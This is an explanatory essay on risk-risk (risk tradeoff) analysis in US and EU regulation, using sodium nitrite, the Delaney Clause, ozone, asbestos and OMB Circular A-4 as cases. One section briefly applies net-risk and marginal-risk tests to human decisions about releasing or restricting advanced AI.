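# What risk-risk analysis in regulation teaches about judging AI by its net effect on catastrophe

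## What risk-risk analysis is and what a net-risk test asks

Risk-risk analysis compares the risks that a decision lowers with the risks it raises. It is sometimes called risk tradeoff analysis. Regulators, courts and risk analysts have developed it since about 1980, mostly for rules on food, drugs, cars, pollution and workplaces, where a measure against one danger often creates another.

Sodium nitrite is an early and often-used example. Meat producers add it to bacon, ham and sausages for colour and flavour, and to stop the bacterium *Clostridium botulinum* from growing and producing the toxin that causes botulism, a rare and often fatal food poisoning. McCutcheon's *Nitrosamines in Bacon*, a 1984 account from inside the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), put nitrite-cured meat at about a tenth of the American food supply. In 1978, a large rat study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology,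 commissioned by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), suggested that nitrite itself causes cancer. Banning nitrite would have removed both a suspected carcinogen and a defence against botulism. *Does Nitrite Cause Cancer?* (1980), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, called this a "regulatory dilemma".

### The terms

The *target risk* is the danger a decision-maker sets out to reduce, which for a nitrite ban is cancer. A *countervailing risk* is a danger that rises because of the attempt, in this case botulism. Some authors call these "regulated" and "ancillary" risks.

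An *ancillary benefit* is a reduction in a danger that the regulation wasn't aimed at. In *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, the legal scholars Rascoff and Revesz give the example of a stricter limit on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, which reduced air pollution as intended and also cut deaths from carbon monoxide accidents and suicides. A nitrite ban might have an ancillary benefit too. Meat cured without nitrite is grey, which could put some people off processed meat. Britain's Food Standards Agency links processed meat to cardiovascular disease, so any resulting fall in heart disease would count in the ban's favour.

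The *baseline* is what would happen without the decision, and every effect is a difference from it. This is easy to get wrong, even with nitrite. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/2108* (2023) reports that the European Food Safety Authority estimated in 2017 that nitrite added to food made up about 17 per cent of people's dietary exposure. The rest occurs naturally or comes from contamination, so even a complete ban on the additive would leave most of the exposure.

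Whipple (1985), in *Redistributing Risk*, observed that people no longer see botulism as a serious threat, and they are right, but only because producers use nitrite. A regulator who expects few cases after a nitrite ban because there are few now is mistakenly using the baseline, in which producers use nitrite, to predict what would happen without it. The baseline matters for occupational risks too. Workers who clean up a hazardous waste site may get hurt, but Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, points out that the clean-up accounts only for the difference between that risk and the one they would have run in another job.

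### Two tests that can disagree

A *net-risk test* judges a decision by the change in total risk:

net change in risk = (increases in other risks) − (reduction in the target risk) − (ancillary benefits)

Each term is a change from the baseline, in a common unit such as expected deaths per year. A negative sum means the decision lowers total risk. The sum includes only risks. Other effects, such as the cost of refitting a bacon plant or the pleasure of eating bacon, belong to cost-benefit analysis, which is broader.

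Wiener says the aim is to maximize the difference between the reduction in target risk and the new countervailing risk, which covers the first two terms. The third term, by-product gains, matters because ignoring them makes a rule that has large ones look worse than it is. This omission is the core of Rascoff and Revesz's charge that the method, as practised, is biased against regulation.

An *added-risk test* counts only the risk a decision creates, not the risk it removes. Suppose a preservative would prevent 40 deaths a year from food poisoning and cause 5 from cancer, with no other effects. Allowing it would change the number of deaths by 5 − 40 = −35 a year, so it passes the net-risk test. An added-risk test counts only the 5 deaths from cancer, so the preservative fails if the regulator's limit is one death a year.

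Now suppose the same preservative is already on the market and a regulator is deciding whether to ban it. The ban would cause 40 deaths and prevent 5, a net change of 40 − 5 = +35, so it fails the net-risk test, which again favors the preservative. A regulator who applied the added-risk test as strictly to the ban as to the product would count the 40 new deaths and reject the ban too. The regulator would then forbid both allowing the preservative and removing it, and the outcome would depend on whether it was already on the market. In practice, regulators tend to apply the added-risk test to products and not to bans. Whipple discusses a remark by the lawyer Peter Huber that regulators often seem to assume new products add to total risk, when most of them replace something that had its own risks.

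The added-risk test still has advantages. It requires only one estimate, while the net-risk test requires several, plus a forecast of a world that nobody has observed. It also stops a producer from excusing a measurable harm with a speculative benefit. Wiener, a leading proponent of the net view, warns that some published claims of risk tradeoffs are no doubt exaggerated and that each one needs empirical study. He also takes into account the effort of analysis, so a small side effect may not be worth measuring.

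When one quantity is too uncertain to estimate, an analyst can ask how large it would have to be to reverse the verdict. That figure is the *break-even value*. For the hypothetical preservative, it is 40 cancer deaths a year. Anyone confident that the true number is well below 40 can approve the preservative without knowing the exact number.

### What happened to nitrite

American food law leaned towards an added-risk test. The FDA, with the USDA's agreement, planned to phase nitrite out over several years because no acceptable chemical substitute existed. GAO reported that the Department of Justice found the agencies had no authority for a phase-out and could not delay removing a substance that causes cancer. According to Whipple, "Net risk was ignored" in the early debate over the proposed ban, and people argued much more about the weak cancer evidence and the look of grey meat than about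 the strong evidence on botulism.

The estimate of the target risk then turned out to be poorly supported. After an independent group of pathologists reviewed the 1978 study, the two agencies announced in August 1980 that it did not provide enough evidence that nitrite had caused cancer in the rats. They dropped the idea of removing nitrite from food. A net-risk calculation using the 1978 figures would also have been wrong, because its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the risk estimates used.

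A better-founded cancer worry remained, because nitrite can combine with amines in meat to form nitrosamines, which are known carcinogens. Frying bacon at around 340°F produces them. In 1978 the USDA cut the permitted nitrite in bacon from 200 to 120 parts per million and required producers to add 550 parts per million of sodium ascorbate or erythorbate, which inhibit the reaction. McCutcheon reports that within a year of the start of plant monitoring, nearly all injection-cured bacon was free of confirmable nitrosamines, with nitrite at a level the department considered enough to protect against botulism. He was describing his own department's programme, but he gives specific monitoring figures, including that only six of 241 plants had confirmed violations in 1982.

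The department had also wanted to cut nitrite further, to 40 parts per million, and add potassium sorbate to make up for the lost protection against botulism. In its tests, this bacon had fewer nitrosamines and was adequately protected. But the change, meant to reduce one countervailing risk, introduced others. Some members of the department's taste panels had allergic reactions to the bacon, and later work found that sorbate and nitrite together could form compounds that cause mutations.

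Regulators are still adjusting the balance. As of October 2025, the 2023 European regulation lowers the nitrite limit for a list of meat preparations, including Kasseler, from about 100 to 80 milligrams per kilogram, measured as nitrite ion. (The old limit was written as 150 milligrams of sodium nitrite.) The European Commission's stated aim is to keep nitrosamines as low as possible while keeping meat microbiologically safe. More than forty years after the rat study, experts still dispute both main terms in the formula. In Britain the Food Standards Agency (2025) calls the link to cancer in humans inconclusive and sees no evidence that processed meat without these additives is safer. safefood, the food-safety promotion body for the island of Ireland, reports disagreement over whether producers really need nitrite to prevent botulism.

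### Where the idea came from

Much of the vocabulary of risk-risk analysis comes from medicine, where doctors have long known that treatment can injure. Rascoff and Revesz credit the economist Lester Lave, whose *The Strategy of Social Regulation* (1981) used sodium nitrite as an example, with first explaining "risk-risk" as a concept. In "Richer Is Safer" (1980), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky connected greater wealth with better health, which later writers turned into an argument that the cost of a rule can itself cause deaths. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he argued that safety and risk are inevitably mixed.

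John Graham and Jonathan Wiener brought these strands together in *Risk versus Risk* (1995) and coined the term "risk tradeoff analysis". They also asked why regulators so often look at one risk at a time. They attributed this to agencies with a single mission and narrow legal powers, errors of attention, the burden of deciding, and the absence of the people whom the side effects would hurt. Wiener restates this explanation in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* (2020). In *Health-Health Tradeoffs*, Sunstein (1996) proposed that Congress require agencies to consider the risks that their rules create and to minimise net risk. By 2001 Graham was running the White House office that reviews federal regulations.

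The names "risk-risk" and "health-health" overlap. Sunstein uses "health-health" for every case in which reducing one health risk increases another. Other authors use it only for deaths that occur because the cost of a rule lowers incomes. The narrower sense is more useful because it picks out a distinct and disputed claim.

### Two ways to sort side effects

Graham and Wiener sort countervailing risks by whether the new risk is of the same type as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people.

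| | Same type of risk | Different type of risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Same population** | Risk offset | Risk substitution |
| **Different population** | Risk transfer | Risk transformation |

Replacing an ozone-destroying chemical with another that also destroys ozone is an offset, and subtraction gives the net effect. Banning nitrite is a substitution, because the same bacon eaters exchange some risk of cancer for some risk of botulism, and the analyst needs a way to compare the two diseases. Cleaning up a waste site is a transformation when it spares the neighbours cancer but causes fatal accidents among workers.

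Effluent controls at French nuclear plants are an example of a risk transfer. Whipple describes a 1981 analysis of nine systems for controlling radioactive effluents. In eight of them, the workers who installed or monitored the equipment received a larger radiation dose than the public was spared, in two cases by a ratio of 400 to 1. On dose alone, those eight systems fail a net-risk test. Whipple does not conclude that they were wrong, because workers and the public differ in what they know about the risk, what they have agreed to and whether they are paid for it. The table classifies a new risk by who bears it and how similar it is to the old one, but does not show how it arises.

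Rascoff and Revesz distinguish four ways a regulation can create new risks. In a *direct* tradeoff, the measure itself creates the risk, as when removing nitrite removes its protection. In a *substitution effect*, people switch to another product that has its own risks. The United States banned the sweetener cyclamate as a suspected carcinogen, and consumers turned to saccharin, which then came under the same suspicion. Canada banned saccharin on the evidence of animal tests and kept cyclamate. In a *lulling effect*, people take less care because a safety measure makes them feel protected. Dams, for example, encouraged settlement on flood plains, and the rare large flood then did more damage than before. Finally, the cost of the rule lowers incomes, which may shorten lives.

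The evidence an analyst needs depends on the route by which a regulation creates a new risk. Toxicology may be enough to assess a direct tradeoff. For a substitution effect, the analyst must also forecast what people will buy, and for a lulling effect, how they will behave. Rascoff and Revesz note that the causal link is typically strong in direct tradeoffs and more tenuous in the other three. This leaves open how remote an effect can be and still count.

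The word "substitution" has two meanings here. The nitrite case is a "risk substitution" in Graham and Wiener's table, because the disease changes, but a direct tradeoff in the causal scheme, because botulism can rise without anyone switching products.

### The question for AI

A company or government deciding whether to build, release, delay or restrict an advanced AI system faces the same choice of test. It can ask how much catastrophic risk the system adds, or how the decision changes the total catastrophic risk from all sources. AI policy uses the term *marginal risk* for the risk a system adds beyond what existing systems and tools already make possible. This measures added risk against an explicit baseline but leaves out any danger the system would reduce. A net-risk test would subtract those reductions and, when assessing a delay, count the dangers that grow in the meantime. Wiener's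 2020 essay supports this wider test in principle. He thinks the case for precaution is strongest for risks that could end civilisation, but that analysts must still assess the "catastrophe–catastrophe trade-offs" that such precautions create. However, the methods were developed on cases such as bacon, sweeteners and cars, where deaths can eventually be counted, and applying them to an event with no precedent needs separate justification.

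For a food additive or an AI system, the analysis runs through the same steps:

1. Establish whether the law lets the decision-maker weigh one risk against another.
2. Choose the baseline and the alternatives to compare.
3. List the side effects in both directions, harmful and beneficial.
4. Predict how people and firms will respond.
5. Count the harm of waiting, as in the review of a new drug.
6. Decide whether to include deaths caused by the cost of the decision.
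7. Add up risks that differ in kind and in who bears them.
8. Check whether the sum can still guide the decision when one of the risks is a catastrophe.

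## When the law lets a regulator weigh one risk against another

The agencies that wanted to phase out nitrite slowly in 1978 had no power to do so, however serious the risk of botulism. A regulator can use a net-risk test only if the law allows one, so an analyst has to begin with the statute. Some provisions of American law allow regulators to weigh one risk against another and others forbid it, sometimes within the same act. According to Graham, in *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics* (2008), Congress has occasionally forbidden agencies to balance benefits against costs, but more often its statutes don't address the question.

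Congress produced this mixture piecemeal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Tradeoffs* (2011), separate committees write the statutes on air, water, pesticides and workplaces, and each act ends up with its own criteria.

### The Delaney Clause

In 1958 Congress required food additives to be safe and, in the Delaney Clause, barred the FDA from treating an additive as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals. Congress added a matching clause for colourings in 1960. Both clauses apply an added-risk test with the limit set at zero, so the size of the cancer risk makes no difference.

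Two agencies argued that the clause allowed exceptions for very small risks. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987) the FDA defended its approval of two colourings by arguing that their lifetime cancer risk was below one in a million. Sunstein repeats a comparison from the case, that the risk was less than one two-hundred-thousandth of an average male smoker's. The court still held that Congress had left no room for an exception. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992) the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made a similar argument about pesticide residues and also lost. At that time, residues fell under the clause if they became more concentrated in processed food than in the raw crop.

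The pesticide case also contained a net-risk argument. The clause covered only residues that became concentrated in processing, so a literal reading could favour a more dangerous pesticide whose residue did not. Sunstein observes that the government never seriously made this argument in either case. He thinks that if it had, with convincing facts, the courts should have let the agencies choose the reading that lowered total risk. The judges instead decided whether a tiny risk counts as no risk, which concerns added risk alone.

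In March 1977 the FDA announced that it would ban saccharin after a Canadian study found bladder tumours in rats fed very large amounts. Cyclamate was already off the American market, so a ban would have left dieters and diabetics without a calorie-free sweetener. Many of them protested that they would go back to sugar, which had its own health risks for them. The clause did not let the FDA weigh that claim, which had little controlled evidence behind it. In November 1977 Congress suspended the ban for 18 months and required a warning label, then renewed the suspension several times. Later research indicated that the tumours came from a process in rats that does not apply to people. The FDA withdrew its proposal in 1991, and Congress dropped the label in 2000.

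Congress had thus made an exception for one popular product without changing the rule itself. In 1996 it exempted pesticide residues from the clause. Sunstein, writing that year, described the whole clause as repealed, but it still applies to additives and colourings. In January 2025 the FDA used the colouring clause to revoke its approval of Red No. 3 in food and drugs taken by mouth because the dye causes cancer in male rats, although the agency said that the mechanism does not occur in humans.

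### Statutes that call for a comparison

Three other provisions let a regulator compare risks, each within limits.

| Provision | Question for the regulator | What falls outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Delaney Clause | Does the additive cause cancer in people or animals? | Any danger the additive prevents |
| Safe Drinking Water Act, section 1412(b)(5) | Which limit gives the lowest overall risk, once the side effects of treatment count? | Risks that do not come from drinking water |
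| Pesticide-residue exception (1996) | Does the pesticide protect consumers from a greater risk than its residue poses? | Protection of anyone other than consumers |
| Toxic Substances Control Act, section 6(g) | Does this use bring a substantial benefit to health, the environment or safety, compared with the alternatives? | No kind of risk, but the exemption is optional and temporary |

The drinking-water provision is closest to a pure net-risk test. Water suppliers add chlorine to kill germs, and the chlorine reacts with organic matter to form by-products that may cause cancer. A strict limit on the by-products could lead a supplier to disinfect less. Normally the EPA must set each limit as close as is feasible to a level with no known harm. The U.S. Code's *National drinking water regulations* allows it to choose another level if the treatment needed to meet the normal limit would raise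 the concentration of other contaminants or interfere with treatment for them. If it does, it must "minimize the overall risk of adverse health effects" by balancing the contaminants against each other.

The pesticide exception lets the EPA weigh the risk a pesticide adds against the risk it prevents, but caps the added risk. A fungicide might leave a slightly carcinogenic residue and also stop a mould from producing aflatoxin, a potent carcinogen. The Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation* describes the exception as authorising slightly higher residues in such cases. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 346a* sets narrow conditions. The EPA can use the exception to keep or modify an existing residue limit, but not to set a first one. The yearly risk can be no more than ten times the normal yearly allowance, and the lifetime risk no more than twice the normal lifetime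 allowance. If the normal allowance is spread evenly over a life of 70 years, someone exposed at the yearly maximum reaches the lifetime maximum after 14 years (2 × 70 ÷ 10). A pesticide that exceeds either maximum fails even if it prevents a hundred times the harm it causes. The exception allows no balancing for infants and children, for whom the EPA must find a reasonable certainty of no harm.

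In the Toxic Substances Control Act, Congress put the two tests one after the other. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 2605*, the EPA first decides whether a chemical, as people use it, presents an unreasonable risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". If it does, the EPA must restrict it until it no longer presents that risk. When the EPA then chooses the restriction, it must consider, as far as practicable, whether feasible and healthier substitutes will be available. Under section 6(g), it can also exempt a use for a limited time. Grounds for an exemption include the comparative benefit in the table and a critical use that has no safer feasible alternative.

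### Ozone as a pollutant and a sunscreen

Ground-level ozone irritates the lungs and worsens asthma. It also absorbs some of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts. Most of this protection comes from ozone in the stratosphere, but ground-level ozone contributes a little. In 1997 the EPA tightened its national standard for ground-level ozone to 0.08 parts per million, averaged over eight hours. It declined to count any loss of this protection, arguing that the Clean Air Act directed it to consider only the harm a pollutant does.

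In *American Trucking Associations v. EPA* (1999), the federal appeals court in Washington disagreed. The act requires the EPA's scientific criteria to cover all identifiable effects of a pollutant on public health, and the judges held that this includes good effects as well as bad. They found it strange that a law meant to improve health would make the agency look at only half of a substance's health effects. They sent the question back to the EPA to determine whether the screening benefit existed and, if it did, to assess ozone's net effect on health.

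The case went on to the Supreme Court over other issues. In 2001 the Court held that the EPA may not consider the cost of compliance when it sets these standards. Justice Breyer wrote in a separate opinion that the agency could still consider whether a rule makes people safer overall. Rascoff and Revesz treat his opinion as an explicit endorsement of risk tradeoff analysis. A rule that causes more illness than it prevents does not protect public health, so the agency can judge it a failure without assigning any dollar values.

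In January 2003 the EPA made its final decision to keep the standard. It concluded that any change in ultraviolet exposure would probably be very small from a public health perspective. It also found the link between its ozone programme and people's exposure too uncertain to justify weaker protection against well-demonstrated lung damage. The programme would lower ozone mostly at certain times and places, and the effect on skin cancer would depend on who was outdoors then, for how long and in what clothing.

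The economists Randall Lutter and Howard Gruenspecht objected to the agency's approach. They argued that the EPA, which had for years estimated skin cancers and cataracts to justify protecting ozone in the stratosphere, could apply similar methods to ozone near the ground. Their argument for consistency is good, but it does not establish the size of the effect. Thinning of the stratospheric layer affects whole regions all year, whereas smog controls change ozone unevenly, so applying the older method to ground-level ozone requires extra assumptions.

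"Small" and "uncertain" are also different reasons for leaving something out. A small effect cannot change the verdict, but leaving out an effect that is only uncertain amounts to counting it as zero, which is unlikely to be the best estimate. The EPA could have calculated how many extra skin cancers and cataracts would cancel the gain to people's lungs. Even a rough upper estimate well below that break-even number would have justified the standard better than an appeal to uncertainty.

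### Asbestos and its substitutes

In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA issued a rule banning nearly all asbestos products in stages. It expected the ban to prevent about 200 deaths from cancer. Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, threw out most of the rule.

The court rejected the EPA's asbestos ban partly because of the risks of substitutes. Builders would replace asbestos-cement pipe with plastic pipe, for example, whose production involves vinyl chloride, a known carcinogen. Evidence, some of it from work the agency had commissioned, also suggested that asbestos-free brakes could perform worse on vehicles designed for asbestos linings and so cause fatal crashes. The EPA replied that it did not have to assess these dangers before acting, and that a ban would push industry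 to develop better materials. The judges held that without such an assessment the agency could not show that its ban would make people safer.

The court did not require the EPA to find and test every possible substitute. But if an interested party presented credible evidence that the likely substitutes were toxic, the agency had to compare their dangers with those of asbestos and explain why its rule was still reasonable. The court's second main objection was that the act at that time required the "least burdensome" adequate measure, and the EPA had not shown that measures short of a ban would fail.

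After the ruling, the EPA did not restrict another established chemical under this power until 2019. It is hard to say how much of the delay came from the duty to study substitutes, because the "least burdensome" requirement, which Congress removed in 2016, was at least as difficult to meet.

In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. The EPA took countervailing risks into account when it set the timetable. Some chlorine plants used asbestos filters. The EPA ended imports for these plants at once but gave them between five and twelve years to convert, because water suppliers depend on chlorine for disinfection. It also had to consider that the main replacement technology uses PFAS, long-lasting synthetic chemicals that the agency regulates too.

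Challenges to the new ban went to the Fifth Circuit again. In June 2025 the EPA told the court that it would reconsider the rule, and in July it withdrew that plan. The EPA is handling asbestos already in older buildings separately. It found in November 2024 that this asbestos presents an unreasonable risk, and the U.S. Code requires a final rule within two years of such a finding, or up to four with an extension.

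### Who must raise a side effect, and who must prove it

In the asbestos case the objector had to raise the countervailing risk and the agency had to answer. Rascoff and Revesz quote a series of bills from the 1990s on "substitution risks", each of which would have moved more of the work of finding these risks from the objector to the agency. A 1995 House bill would have required an agency to describe such a risk only if someone had given it the information. A 1997 Senate bill extended this to information reasonably available to the agency, and a 1999 House bill would have required agencies to evaluate substitution risks for every health, safety or environmental rule.

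An existing provision on fuels goes further. Sunstein reports that it bars the EPA from banning a fuel additive unless the agency finds that the ban will not lead to other fuels or additives whose emissions are equally or more dangerous. If the EPA cannot tell, it has to leave the additive on the market. The pesticide exception reverses the burden. After five years the EPA must review whether the special conditions still hold, and under the U.S. Code it must modify or revoke the limit unless someone has demonstrated that they do.

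The law can also require stronger evidence for benefits than for harms. When the EPA proposes a drinking-water limit, the U.S. Code requires it to analyse health benefits, including those from other contaminants the treatment also removes, if the record gives a factual basis for thinking them "likely to occur". The EPA must also analyse any increased health risk that "may occur" as a side effect. An agency that followed this wording closely would count a speculative harm and ignore an equally speculative benefit. Congress may have wanted extra caution about side effects, but using two standards of proof biases the analysis against the rule.

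Some division of the burden of producing evidence is reasonable. Manufacturers usually know more than a regulator about what they would use in place of a banned material, but they also have an incentive to report a substitute's dangers and not its advantages. Requiring objectors to produce credible evidence means the regulator doesn't have to investigate every conjecture, but someone still has to look for effects that no company has an interest in mentioning.

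### When an investigation is worth its cost

Sunstein wants a general duty to consider net risk because, like Graham and Wiener, he thinks selective attention keeps officials from seeing side effects. He proposes that courts let agencies weigh side effects unless Congress has clearly forbidden it, and that courts treat rules that raise total risk as arbitrary and therefore unlawful. He also wants Congress to add the duty to the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules. Agencies would have to ensure, as far as feasible, that their rules do not create countervailing risks greater than those they regulate.

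The words "as far as feasible" matter because an agency could spend all its time on side effects and never regulate anything. Sunstein's rule for when to investigate has three parts:

- the cost of delay, which depends on how serious the target risk is and how long the study would take
- the cost of gathering and evaluating the information
- the chance that the study will lead to a different and better decision

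Suppose a rule would prevent 60 deaths a year for ten years, but has a 5 per cent chance of also bringing in a substitute that kills 100 people a year, for a net loss of 40 lives a year. A six-month study would show whether this would happen. If there is no deadly substitute, waiting for the study means 30 deaths that the rule would have prevented. If there is one, waiting avoids a net loss of 400 lives over the ten years. Waiting would therefore lose an expected 0.95 × 30 = 28.5 lives and save an expected 0.05 × 400 = 20, so the agency should go ahead without the study. Ignoring its monetary cost, the study is worth the wait only if the chance of a deadly substitute is above about 7 per cent (30 ÷ 430).

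An agency needs a rough idea of the side effect before it can decide whether to study it. Sunstein admits that this is circular and that the first judgement will involve guesswork. But the guess need not be precise. In the example, an official only has to judge whether the chance is clearly above or below 7 per cent.

The calculation also changes if the agency can adopt the rule and study the substitute at the same time. If it can withdraw a bad rule after six months, the mistake causes 20 deaths instead of 400, and the benefits of a good rule aren't delayed. Sunstein reasons similarly about asbestos. The EPA could have investigated brake linings straight away because substitutes already existed. For products that had no substitute yet, he thinks it may have been reasonable to regulate first and assess replacements once they existed.

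As Sunstein describes the law, agencies have wide freedom to stop at this preliminary stage. One issue in *UAW v. OSHA* was whether the cost of workplace-safety rules could itself cause deaths. OSHA, the federal agency that issues those rules, could lawfully decide that the evidence for this was too speculative to use. Sunstein thinks judges should press agencies harder when someone presents strong evidence, as carmakers did about fuel economy and crash safety in *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. NHTSA*.

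### When a legislature may forbid the question

Congress can have good reasons for telling an agency to ignore side effects. Sunstein's example is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors. Stricter rules make nuclear power more expensive, which may lead utilities to burn more coal and so cause more acid rain. Congress might decide that reactor accidents are serious, that any one rule will barely affect coal use, and that the commission lacks the staff to forecast energy markets. This applies his test for investigations to a whole class of decisions at once, which avoids arguing the point each time. It is sensible as long as the side effect is small across the class.

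Congress might also leave a rule's side effects to another agency. If rules on air pollution lead to smaller cars, the highway safety agency can deal with the added danger in crashes. Sunstein accepts this in principle but finds no evidence that agencies systematically respond to risks created by one another's rules. He also describes bans on comparison that have worse origins, such as a scare in the news or an industry that gains when a danger moves elsewhere.

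Neither good reason for barring a regulator from weighing risks fits the Delaney Clause well. The FDA has the expertise to compare the health effects of foods, and no other agency is responsible for monitoring what people eat after a ban. The better defence of the clause is that a flat prohibition is hard for industry to weaken with disputed studies.

That defence is part of a wider objection that a duty to consider net risk lets opponents stall rules. Rascoff and Revesz argue that review by the White House and the courts reinforces the bias they see in the method. Any company facing a costly rule can commission a study of some possible side effect, which the agency then has to answer. Stopping a rule also does not produce a better one. The Congressional Research Service points out that officials usually have to either approve or reject a rule, and that rejecting it means starting the process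 again.

Graham disagrees that such analysis works only against regulation. He says that benefit-cost analysis helped him protect and advance life-saving rules, including limits on diesel exhaust, at the White House review office. He is defending his own record, but his examples show that the effect depends partly on who applies the method. They are weaker evidence of what happens in court, where the companies and campaigners who sue choose which side effects the judges hear about.

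The remedy a court chooses also affects how much opponents of a rule can gain from delay. In the ozone case, the court left the standard in place while the EPA studied ultraviolet light, and the agency reaffirmed the standard less than four years later. In the asbestos case, the court cancelled most of the ban, and the EPA took 33 years to issue another.

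## Choosing the baseline and the alternatives to compare

A regulator who is legally allowed to weigh one risk against another still has to forecast the baseline, which is what would happen without the decision, and choose which alternatives to compare. A poor forecast or a poor choice of alternatives can reverse the conclusion, even when everyone agrees on how toxic each substance is.

### The world without the decision

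The baseline for judging a rule is what would have happened without it, but people often use the world before the rule instead. Suppose a product kills 1,000 people a year, and deaths are already falling by 5 per cent a year because buyers are switching to something else. A regulator restricts the product, and five years later it kills 700 people a year. A before-and-after comparison would suggest the rule prevents 300 deaths a year. But without the rule, deaths would have fallen to about 774 (1,000 × 0.95⁵), so the rule prevents about 74.

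The same mistake can make a good rule look bad. If deaths had been rising by 5 per cent a year, they would have reached about 1,276 without the rule. A rule that held them to 1,100 would prevent 176 deaths a year, even though deaths would be higher than when the rule began.

The EPA (2017) tells its analysts to raise questions about the baseline early, because the level of detail they choose limits which comparisons they can make later. It also accepts that court and statutory deadlines limit how long the analysis can take.

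In Circular A-4, first issued in 2003, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) instructs American agencies to use a forecast of the world without the proposed rule as their baseline. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) lists the factors an agency should consider: changes in the market, outside events that alter the benefits or costs, other regulations, and how well firms comply with existing rules. An agency that ignores changes in the market can overstate a rule's effect. For example, American industry had been giving up asbestos for years before the EPA's 1989 ban, so an analyst who measured the ban against consumption in the early 1970s would have credited it with a decline that had other causes.

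When an agency writes a rule to carry out a statute, it must also choose whether to include the statute in the baseline. Suppose the statute requires factories to cut a pollutant by 50 per cent, and the agency's rule requires 60 per cent. The rule's effect is 60 per cent if the baseline leaves out the statute, but only the last ten percentage points if the baseline includes it. The larger figure measures what Congress and the agency achieved together, and the smaller one measures what the agency added. An agency that wants its rule to look important has a reason to report only the larger figure.

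Agencies often handle baselines badly. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that is generally sceptical of regulation, graded the baselines in agencies' analyses from 2008 to 2010 and gave them an average of 2.4 out of 5. More than a quarter of the 72 rules received one of the two lowest grades. Four scored zero because the baseline was unclear or missing, and 15 scored one, which suggests that the agency had asserted a baseline without evidence. These grades are judgements that the centre's scepticism may have influenced, but anyone can check whether an analysis contains a baseline.

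### Alternatives to doing nothing

A decision can do better than the baseline of inaction and still be a poor choice. Suppose a food contaminant kills 100 people a year and a regulator has three options.

| Option | Deaths from the contaminant | Deaths from side effects | Total deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Ban the food | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Limit the contaminant and add an inhibitor | 30 | 10 | 40 |

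The ban saves 30 lives a year compared with doing nothing, so it passes the net-risk test, but it leads to 30 more deaths a year than the limit. An analyst who compared the ban only with doing nothing would report a success. The USDA's eventual rule for bacon resembled the third option.

In the 2003 Circular, OMB asks agencies to analyse at least three options: the one they prefer, a stricter one and a weaker one. It also asks them to work out what each increase in strictness adds. If an agency compares every option only with doing nothing, a large gain from an easy first increase in strictness can hide the harm from the last one.

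OMB also tells agencies to look for ancillary benefits and countervailing risks. In its examples, fuel-economy standards for light trucks may reduce pollution from refineries and may also make the trucks less safe in a crash. Agencies can leave out side effects that are minor or highly speculative, and should concentrate on those large enough to change the ranking of the options. This filter is useful because a side effect of the same size under every option cannot affect the choice between them, however serious it is, though it still matters for whether to act at all.

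Unlike the Safe Drinking Water Act, the Circular applies the same standard of evidence to side effects as to direct effects.

An alternative also has to be feasible. The economist Harold Demsetz used the term "nirvana" approach for comparing a real arrangement with an ideal one that nobody can bring about. A regulator makes this mistake by rejecting the limit in the table because a perfect substitute would cause no deaths, when nobody can supply that substitute.

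Graham and Noe (2026) argue in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review* that courts increasingly expect agencies to examine alternatives, and that American law now requires agencies to consider costs, benefits and other policies unless a statute forbids it. In one of their examples, a federal court in Texas struck down a Federal Trade Commission rule on merger notices in 2026, partly because the commission had not considered less burdensome options. Both worked in the White House review office from 2001 to 2006, and Graham ran it when OMB issued the 2003 Circular. They acknowledge that this may bias them.

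### Which version of the Circular applies

OMB published a much longer Circular A-4 in November 2023. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) reports that it applied to proposed rules from March 2024. It was due to cover the remaining final rules from January 2025, but OMB rescinded it that February and reinstated the 2003 text. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026) dates the rescission to January, probably because President Trump ordered the change on 31 January. An archived White House page, *Regulatory Matters*, still lists the 2003 text as "superseded and rescinded", which is no longer true.

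The reversal made little difference to risk-risk analysis. Both versions call for a forecast of the world without the rule. In the 2023 version, OMB had replaced the terms "ancillary benefits" and "countervailing risks" with "additional benefits and costs", and the reversal restored the older terms. Cordes, who reviewed the 2023 draft for OMB, wrote in February 2026 that the 2003 Circular still gives useful guidance, although he would have liked it to cover more.

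In a January 2026 rule on gas turbines, the EPA announced that it would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting air emissions while it considered other techniques. It argued that the dollar figures suggested more certainty than the evidence supported. According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), the EPA will still estimate how much a rule reduces emissions. A net-risk test doesn't need dollar values, but it does need estimates of illnesses and deaths as well as tonnes of pollutant. If the agency also stops estimating how many people the pollution harms, nobody can compare the main benefit of a rule with its side effects.

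### Medical devices and gradual drift

Some regulators avoid much of this forecasting by asking whether a new product is about as safe as one already in use. This method takes little work and doesn't hold new products to a stricter standard than old ones, but the answer is unreliable if the comparison product is poorly chosen.

Most medical devices that need a review in the United States go through such a comparison, under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a *predicate*, a device already legally on the market. It does not have to prove independently that the new device is safe and effective. The two devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions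 of safety.

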